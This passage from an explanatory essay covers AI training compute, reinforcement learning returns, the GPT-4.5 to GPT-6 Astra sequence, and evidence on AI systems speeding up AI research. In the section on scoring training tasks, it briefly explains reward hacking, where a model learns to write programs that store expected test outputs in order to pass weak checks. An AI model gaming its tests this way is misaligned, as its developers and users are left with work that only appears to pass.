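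As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, an open project that trains a model to GPT-2's level for $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes divides this into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better training text. Only the total and the trend in hardware prices are measured, and he chose plausible values for the other factors. Even so, his 5 for algorithms and 8 for text are close to the 3.7 for models and 12.0 for text in the later experiment, which also started from GPT-2.

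Byrnes's account conflicts with that of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that software improves about fourfold a year, or about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, a company might use its chips at 60 percent of their capacity, buy more of them, and drop to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its programmers then restore the 60 percent, the company may record a 1.5-fold gain in software, even though it has already counted the larger cluster as growth in compute. One reader replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may be higher than in earlier years.

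Other readers thought the factor of 10 was too low. One listed more than a dozen techniques from the DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 reports that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including Muon, an optimiser that the reader estimated gives about a twofold gain. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covers only the period up to mid-2023. Byrnes raised his estimate from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10 in response to such comments.

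The same reader pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth as much compute as two openly published model families from 2023 to reach a given score on HellaSwag, and saw this as evidence of better algorithms at DeepMind. Byrnes answered that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Nobody outside DeepMind can separate the two explanations, and comparing finished models has the problem that Whitfill described.

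One reader raised a more basic objection, that reinforcement learning should count as a gain in efficiency because it lets a small model match a much larger one that has only had pre-training. On this view, Byrnes's figure is low partly because he puts the most important recent advance in another category. The objection is sound if the aim is to explain capability. But Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, set out to explain estimates of pre-training efficiency, and his narrower definition is reasonable for that purpose.

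### Software gains that use up compute and text

If these accounts are roughly right, most of the known gains in pre-training depended on more compute or more text. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grew because training runs grew. If runs stopped growing, developers would keep that advantage, but it would no longer increase.

The corrected division of compute is more efficient because it uses more training text. When model size and text grow equally, a thousandfold rise in compute calls for 32 times as much text, compared with about 6 times under the 2020 rule. A developer who cannot find the additional text loses part of the gain. Mixture of experts has a similar requirement, since sparse models work best with more tokens per active parameter.

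Filtering uses up text more directly, because it discards text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion raw tokens. A filter that keeps 10 percent of them leaves 51 trillion, and one that keeps 2 percent leaves about 10 trillion. Four passes over those 10 trillion would supply the 41 trillion needed to train a dense model with Grok 4's compute. A run with a hundred times the compute needs ten times as many tokens, so the developer would have to make 40 passes or loosen the filter. Better filters can still find good pages that earlier ones missed, but the datasets in the 2026 experiment are mostly selections from the same web crawl, and developers can improve the selection only so many times.

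Software progress is a poor substitute for compute and text when both run short, but a better one when only text does. Strong weight decay and averaging several models make limited text go further, and the gains from averaging grow with the compute a developer can use. These methods had little value while text was plentiful, so estimates of software progress based on past models hardly include them. Their past rate of improvement is a poor guide to how fast they could improve once developers need them.

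Post-training is the largest gap in this evidence, because neither experiment covers it. Ho's survey lists a roughly tenfold gain on science and mathematics benchmarks from the first reasoning models, which came from training on tasks with checkable answers rather than on more web text. Scale-dependent improvements take effect only in larger runs, so they cannot easily explain the recent capability gains that came with little growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

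Reinforcement learning may still depend on scale, because a model has to solve a task at least occasionally before training can reward the successful attempts. Forethought cites several studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones. Nobody has published measurements of the compute multiplier from reinforcement learning at a series of model sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did for Transformers.

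## From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra: less training compute, then more

Three OpenAI models offer a public test of how far reinforcement learning has weakened the link between training compute and capability. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the company's largest model at the time and disappointed many people. GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed it with less training compute. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used more training compute than either.

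### A large model and its smaller successor

Up to GPT-4, OpenAI trained each whole-numbered generation with about a hundred times more compute than the one before. GPT-4.5 was another very large pre-training run, but it lacked the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's reasoning models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

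OpenAI does not disclose how much compute it uses to train its models. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is almost certainly too high. Josh You calculated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, so a run four times as large would take about 800,000. By his estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve users. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 took slightly less compute to train than Grok 4, which would put it a little below 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5 took about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, or 10²⁶ FLOP.

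Before September 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning models then showed that post-training could achieve much more. In an illustration by Epoch AI, a developer using the older methods spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the newer methods, the developer gets the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, which cuts the total about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million.

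These amounts are only an illustration. The tenfold cut in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and the figure varies by benchmark. The compute estimates above suggest that GPT-5 used a quarter or a fifth of GPT-4.5's compute, a smaller cut than in the illustration. But GPT-5 was also the better model, so OpenAI used part of the gain to improve capability rather than to reduce compute.

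The saving made it possible for GPT-5 to be smaller. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 mainly because it was short of time. Developers need many trial runs to find reinforcement learning settings that work, and each trial takes longer with a larger model because the model has to carry out the tasks itself. Good training tasks also take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A new pre-training run would have delayed the start of reinforcement learning by months.

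OpenAI was also short of chips. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of its GPUs for three months, which Josh You told Transformer "would be pretty irresponsible". OpenAI may also have preferred a small model because it would cost less to run, although it could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one.

Other companies made similar choices. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The largest models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform its competitors.

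### Learning from scored attempts

Pre-training needs text that somebody has already written, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own. The new information comes from the score that text receives.

In one common method, the model attempts the same mathematics problem 16 times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Suppose four attempts are right and score 1, while the other twelve score 0. The average score is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The training software changes the parameters in proportion to these differences, making the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. Over many problems, steps that tend to lead to a right answer, such as checking a result or starting again after a mistake, become more common.

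Training after pre-training can produce large gains for the compute it uses. Epoch AI, in an essay with writers from Google DeepMind, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, rose from 10 to 71 percent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Those steps took a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model. OpenAI probably developed o1 from GPT-4o, with additional training that likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77 percent, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI judges that using the same compute for further pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

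However, marking an attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, even if the attempt runs to thousands of tokens, whereas in pre-training the model learns from every token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pre-training for the same compute. That information is still useful because it bears directly on whether the model can do the task.

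### The supply of tasks

A developer who replaces text with reinforcement learning needs a supply of tasks whose difficulty suits the model. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and all fail or all succeed, every score equals the average, so the parameters do not change. On average, each attempt yields one bit of information if the model solves the task half the time, 0.47 bits if it succeeds 10 percent of the time, and only 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1 or 99 percent of the time.

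Tasks therefore become less useful for training as models improve. A larger model can still learn from a document that smaller models have trained on, but a model cannot learn by this method from a problem it solves on every attempt. Benchmark scores indicate how quickly this can happen. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Problems of the same difficulty would be of little use as training tasks for the next model.

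The scoring also has to be reliable, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score. If the tests for a programming task checked only ten inputs, a program that stored the ten expected outputs would pass, and reinforcement learning would teach the model to write more programs like it. Tasks such as writing a legal brief or a business plan have no answer key or test, so a developer needs either expert graders or a reward model, which is a separate model trained to score attempts.

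Developers can use compute to produce some of the tasks and grading they lack. Moonshot used models to generate practice environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and grading criteria. OpenAI researchers credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their system's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But generated tasks have the same weakness as unchecked synthetic text, because mistakes in the grading carry over into training. Epoch AI thought that how fast developers could build such environments probably limited the growth of reinforcement learning, which by one estimate was already tenfold every four months. The supply of tasks thus depends on human work in a way that the supply of chips does not, which is one reason developers have been spending billions of dollars on outside data suppliers.

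### How returns level off

With enough tasks, a developer can keep adding compute to reinforcement learning, but the gains shrink. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of test problems solved:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solves before reinforcement learning, C is the compute spent on that training, and A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows. M is the compute at which R is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent with a ceiling of 60 percent and B = 1. It reaches 40 percent at C = M, 56.4 percent at 10M and 59.6 percent at 100M, so the first tenfold increase in compute adds about 16 points and the second adds about 3.

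Khatri and colleagues found that many choices of method change how quickly a model approaches its performance ceiling but barely change the ceiling itself, while other choices do move it. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it passed a smaller model's final performance with about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. If this holds at the frontier, reinforcement learning gives developers a reason to return to larger pre-training runs. A curve fitted to the early part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run accurately forecast the rest. However, Astra's cluster provides that many GPU-hours in about one hour, so the study covers only a tiny part of the relevant range of compute.

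In October 2025, Ord used charts published by OpenAI to make a pessimistic estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning compute. Giving a reasoning model 100 times as much compute per answer typically raised its AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent. A 100-fold rise in reinforcement learning compute raised the score only from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the gain. In a later chart covering o1 and o3, the score rose from 26 to 88 percent as reinforcement learning compute rose 10,000-fold. Ord concluded that a 10,000-fold rise in reinforcement learning compute improves performance about as much as a 100-fold rise in compute per answer.

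He then compared this with pre-training. Other researchers had estimated that a 100-fold rise in training compute has the same effect as a roughly 1,000-fold rise in the compute used to run the model. By Ord's rule, that equals a millionfold rise in reinforcement learning compute. Each tenfold rise in reinforcement learning compute would then match about a 2.2-fold rise in pre-training compute (100^(1/6)).

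While reinforcement learning was a small part of training, scaling it up added little to total compute. If it takes 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pre-training compute. That is 9 percent more compute for a gain that would otherwise require more than twice as much pre-training. If reinforcement learning already takes as much compute as pre-training, as a launch chart suggested for Grok 4, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

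Ord's rates conflict with Epoch AI's view that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. By Ord's figures, tripling reinforcement learning compute helps only as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 1.4. But the disagreement hardly affects how long reinforcement learning remains the better use of additional compute. On Ord's figures, it does so until it reaches a third of pre-training compute, and on Epoch AI's until the two are about equal. Starting from 1 percent of pre-training compute and growing tenfold every four months, reinforcement learning compute passes a third after six months and reaches equality after eight.

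There is little evidence for the estimate. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original o1 chart, and the AIME covers only one kind of mathematics. As Ord recognised, a straight line between compute and score can only be the middle of a curve. The results of Khatri and colleagues imply that returns near the ceiling are worse than Ord's rule predicts, but also that a better pre-trained model can raise the ceiling.

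A few readers disputed Ord's claim that pre-training had also stalled. One pointed out that GPT-4.5 scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. On this view, OpenAI shifted spending to reinforcement learning because it gave a better return at the time, so the shift isn't evidence that larger pre-training runs had stopped working. Another argued that GPT-4.5 was too small a step to judge by, because the data centres expected by 2028 to 2030 would allow runs more than a hundred times larger.

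Ord answered that people had been far more impressed by the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that a model's loss can keep falling without much practical benefit. If developers had only Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes, training on more rhymes would improve the model's predictions but would not make it much more useful. The SWE-bench objection is a good one, since a tenfold higher score on real programming work is a practical gain. But the score shows only that GPT-4.5 was better than a model almost two years older, and methods had improved in the meantime.

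### The return to a larger run

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. It reasoned that post-training would soon be too expensive to keep growing much faster than the total, and that OpenAI was about to receive many more chips. It also acknowledged that a shortage of good text or training tasks might limit compute.

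The prediction came true. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying that Astra's training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* places the run at the Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI plans to have 400,000 GPUs for what comes after Astra.

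Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian translation of a New York Times article, puts Astra's training compute at almost 10²⁷ FLOP. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) traces the figure to Epoch AI and explains how Epoch AI estimates compute when a developer publishes no total. One method is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of capacity used. If 100,000 recent Nvidia chips can each perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 percent of capacity, together they perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that rate, reaching 10²⁷ would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, so the estimate is plausible.

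| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | somewhat below 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | almost 10²⁷ |

Bhatia lists GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Astra. Growth looks unbroken in this list because it omits GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, between which compute fell. Even after compute rose again, its overall growth was slower than before. Astra came three and a half years after GPT-4 and took nearly 48 times as much compute, which is growth of about threefold a year. Fivefold annual growth would have brought OpenAI to about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Transformer had calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to keep up the old pattern. OpenAI reached that level with Astra, one generation and thirteen months later.

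The forecast by You was that there would be no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. He may still have been right, because the estimate for Astra covers the whole training run, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that compute went to reinforcement learning.

Astra went to the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first two rows of the table come from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and the others from OpenAI's announcement.

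| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 166 | 164 | 162 |
| ECI, software engineering only | 164 | 167 | – |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% | 83.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6% | 52.6% | 22.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | – |

Astra's lead depends on the measure. It is far ahead in mathematics and scientific computing, but Anthropic's model does better on software engineering and on the Artificial Analysis index, where Astra barely improves on OpenAI's previous model. A two-point lead on the ECI is also smaller than the usual uncertainty. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held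 the top two places, and Epoch AI had changed how it calculates the ECI.

GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points above GPT-5, which is set at 150 on the ECI scale. OpenAI made that gain in thirteen months, while its training compute rose almost tenfold. Reasoning models had improved at close to the same pace since late 2024, and much of that improvement came without larger training runs. Within the Llama families that Ho and colleagues studied, a tenfold rise in compute brought about as much improvement as 0.7 years of progress at the frontier's pace at that time. If the same relationship held for OpenAI's models, compute could explain up to about two thirds of the gain from GPT-5 to Astra. The share would be smaller if the frontier now advances faster than it did then.

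The design seems to have changed too. *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026) calls the model "lightly looped", which means it sends each token through some of its layers more than once. Training a model that used all its layers twice would take about 12ND operations instead of 6ND. Estimates based on chips and running time include these extra operations, but estimates based on model size miss them.

### Compute outside the final run

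These totals cover only the final training run. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and the total was a reasonable indicator of capability. In their joint essay, Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers give three reasons the total has become a worse indicator: a FLOP of reasoning training can add far more capability than a FLOP of pre-training, developers use compute on other models that help with the training, and tools add to what a finished model can do.

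The largest omission from training compute is the compute used to run the model after training. Generating one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the 100-billion-parameter model in the worked example needs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. If reasoning makes the output 30 times longer, which Ord found to be typical of the first reasoning models, the answer needs 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Producing 1.5 billion such answers takes as much compute as the entire training run, which used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

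Ord attributes most of the improvement in those first reasoning models to longer reasoning, and a smaller part to better reasoning of the same length. Reinforcement learning was still necessary, because earlier models could not make good use of so many additional tokens. But a developer who counts only training compute sees a large gain from almost no extra compute, and misses the extra compute used for every later answer.

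A model's score depends on how much compute it uses on each problem, and OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting. The capacity to run models at high effort is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in operations grew 2.6-fold. The two rates differ because running agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips.

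Ord's estimates led him to expect further progress to come mainly from using more compute when models are run. Astra is some evidence against this. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. OpenAI also found that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. Time and tokens are imperfect measures of compute, since a larger model performs more operations per token and faster software reduces the time per task. Still, Astra did better with less reasoning, so longer reasoning cannot be the main explanation for its improvement.

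The compute used to train a teacher model, whose output helps train another model, is harder to trace. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, and generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate such data, but President Biden's executive order, since revoked, did not, and Epoch AI's totals don't either. None of these counts includes the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o. Reward models are another gap, because a developer may have to generate and score millions of answers to train one.

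If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to write training material for GPT-5, counting GPT-4.5's training compute toward GPT-5's total would turn the apparent fall in compute between the two models into a rise. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did so. Epoch AI thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including all experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

Tools add capability without any training compute. According to the joint essay, OpenAI's o3 does much better with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a better programmer by giving it access to files and other programs. Small differences in set-up can also matter. Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, compared with 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5, but it ran with OpenAI's own software and two changed settings, which may account for part of the gap.

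### Compute as a ranking, a trend and a cause

Training compute failed as a way of ranking models in 2025. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 despite using less compute, and it matched Grok 4 with a fifth as much. Mertens and colleagues found that companies' methods differ in efficiency by more than a factor of five, so such results are to be expected. Astra's first place on the ECI is only weak evidence that compute ranks models well again, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute was used to train Astra's closest rival. Epoch AI notes that developers have revealed too little about several large models for a direct estimate of their training compute.

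Over the longer period from GPT-4 to Astra, OpenAI's training compute and model capability still rose greatly together. But relying on that trend in early 2025 would have led to a serious forecasting mistake. A forecaster would have expected a better OpenAI model to need more compute than GPT-4.5, perhaps 10²⁷ FLOP, and to wait for new data centres. A better model arrived within six months and used about a tenth of that compute.

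The sequence is least informative about whether more compute causes more capability. GPT-5 had less pre-training than GPT-4.5 but far more reinforcement learning, so it could have succeeded even if OpenAI gave up large gains by choosing not to do more pre-training. With Astra, the company changed nearly everything at once. In its announcement, OpenAI credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and describes targeted training for professional work. OpenAI's researchers can compare small and large versions of the same recipe, and the company's willingness to pay for the larger run suggests that they expected scale to help. But the same chips also run experiments and serve customers, so the purchase of 400,000 GPUs is weak evidence about the return on pre-training.

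OpenAI may have had enough text to train Astra, so the model doesn't show that adding compute still helps once text runs out. If all of Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP went into pre-training, a dense model at 20 tokens per parameter would have used about 58 trillion tokens, and a sparse one at Nesov's 240 tokens per active parameter about 200 trillion. Both are below the estimated 300 trillion tokens of usable human-written text, though the next run may need more than that.

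## AI systems that do AI research: progress without larger training runs

A developer who cannot find enough text for a larger training run could keep runs the same size and improve the software instead. Until recently, the number and skill of human researchers limited the pace of such improvements. If AI systems do the research, each software improvement also produces better researchers, and capability could rise quickly while training compute stays flat. This is the strongest argument that algorithms will overtake compute as the main source of progress. If it is right, forecasts that extend the trend in training compute will greatly underestimate how fast capability rises.

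### The returns to research effort

Whether such a loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed for a given capability halves. R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as efficiency rises. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

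Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort available. If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the one before, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort as the one before, so it takes twice as long. The table shows the months needed for each doubling if the first takes a year.

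| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |
| All four | 180 | 48 | 31 |

With r = 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Some limit that the model leaves out has to stop them. For instance, training software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

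### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

People still do much of the research, which weakens the feedback loop. The loop then sustains itself only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return r, the rise in research effort from a gain in capability, and the gain in capability from a rise in efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have each grown about threefold a year. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI. With r = 1, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

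The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

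This conclusion depends heavily on r, which depends on the disputed speed of software progress. The table shows r recalculated for several estimates of that speed, assuming that research inputs tripled each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Estimate | r | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 0.37 | 41 percent |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, frontier runs | 0.83 | 18 percent |
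| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 10-fold | Ho's guess, including post-training | 2.1 | 7 percent |

If Ho's guess is right and the staff's reports are accurate, the loop already sustains itself. But self-reports tend to overstate gains. In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and gave reasons to doubt even that. A twofold gain over the 16 points would be only 4 percent per point, which is too little to sustain the loop in any row of the table.

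A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. At 9 percent per point and r = 1, each doubling of efficiency leads to a further 0.56 of a doubling. If people and research compute kept growing threefold a year while training runs stayed the same size, efficiency would eventually grow about twelvefold a year instead of threefold. That is close to the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute from threefold software progress and fivefold growth in training compute combined. With a twofold productivity gain instead of a fourfold one, efficiency would grow less than fivefold a year.

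### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has looked for this acceleration at Anthropic, a leading developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

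METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On the main measurement, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since, 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

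Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. That last figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has been catching up, but it may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump.

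*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If so, software progress must have sped up by more than total progress did. If growth in compute used to supply half of Anthropic's progress, as it did for the frontier in the analysis of the Llama models, software progress would have to triple for total progress to double while compute grows at its old rate.

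METR guesses that AI now causes about 80 percent of the acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. AI still mainly assists people. According to Globaia's account of the assessment, it cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also shares two authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, with the economic model above, so the two works are not independent.

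Anthropic's own figures, as Globaia presents them, show AI doing more of the work. The company divided model development into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did. The share in which Claude did most of the task and a person approved the result rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, but Claude did not fully automate any kind of task. At OpenAI, the share of research compute spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, so it must have started at 1 percent or less.

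These figures show that AI does more of the work, but something else could have caused the faster progress. The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread still in use. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a similar factor, so Anthropic may be getting the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. The low estimate of 1.4 for all developers together fits this account, as does METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. OpenAI also uses coding agents heavily, so a second acceleration in its models would be good evidence that agents are responsible.

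The scores so far fit a one-time jump and a self-reinforcing loop equally well. After a jump, Anthropic's scores would keep rising by about 29 points a year, whereas in a loop strong enough to sustain itself, the yearly gain would keep growing.

### The compute that research consumes

Testing research ideas takes compute, even if training runs stop growing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on research compute with the cost of the final training runs for their released models.

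| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. The totals for the two Chinese companies come from their stock market filings. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu divided each model's training compute by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour and multiplied the result by the chip's hourly price. At a quarter of the chip's peak speed and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million.

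The MiniMax figure is the least certain. About 40 percent of its estimated spending on final runs is a rough estimate for one video model, and leaving out that family of models lowers the share to 12.2 percent. Final runs also use chips more fully than experiments do. If a dollar spent on experiments bought half as many operations as a dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI's final runs would still account for only 18 percent of its research FLOP. A company in this position gains little by giving up large runs. Without any final runs, OpenAI would have had only 11 percent more compute for other research.

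How far a shortage of experiments would slow AI researchers depends on whether better ideas can replace them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and compute stays the same, software progress rises by a factor of only 1.46. Quadrupling labour raises it by a factor of 2.1. To triple software progress without additional compute, Anthropic would need more than seven times as much labour, on top of the growth that had kept progress steady.

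The evidence on labour does not reach that level. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a personal analysis that others at METR dispute, Kwa (2026) assumes the code is as good and concise as before and infers that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. He expects a smaller effect on overall progress because research also needs compute.

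Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more research compute. Taking this into account, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. If METR's 80 percent is divided in the proportions of the formula, AI labour accounts for 44 percent and the compute that goes with it for 36 percent. Much of the acceleration would not have happened if chips had been unavailable, though AI could still be said to have caused the whole 80 percent, since the company bought the additional compute because of AI. METR's finding about training compute does not settle the matter, because research compute can grow much faster than the compute used for final training runs.

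The exponents are uncertain. Earlier work by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour and compute can replace each other in AI research, but the results were inconclusive. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, though its view changed several times during the assessment.

### Improvements that need larger runs

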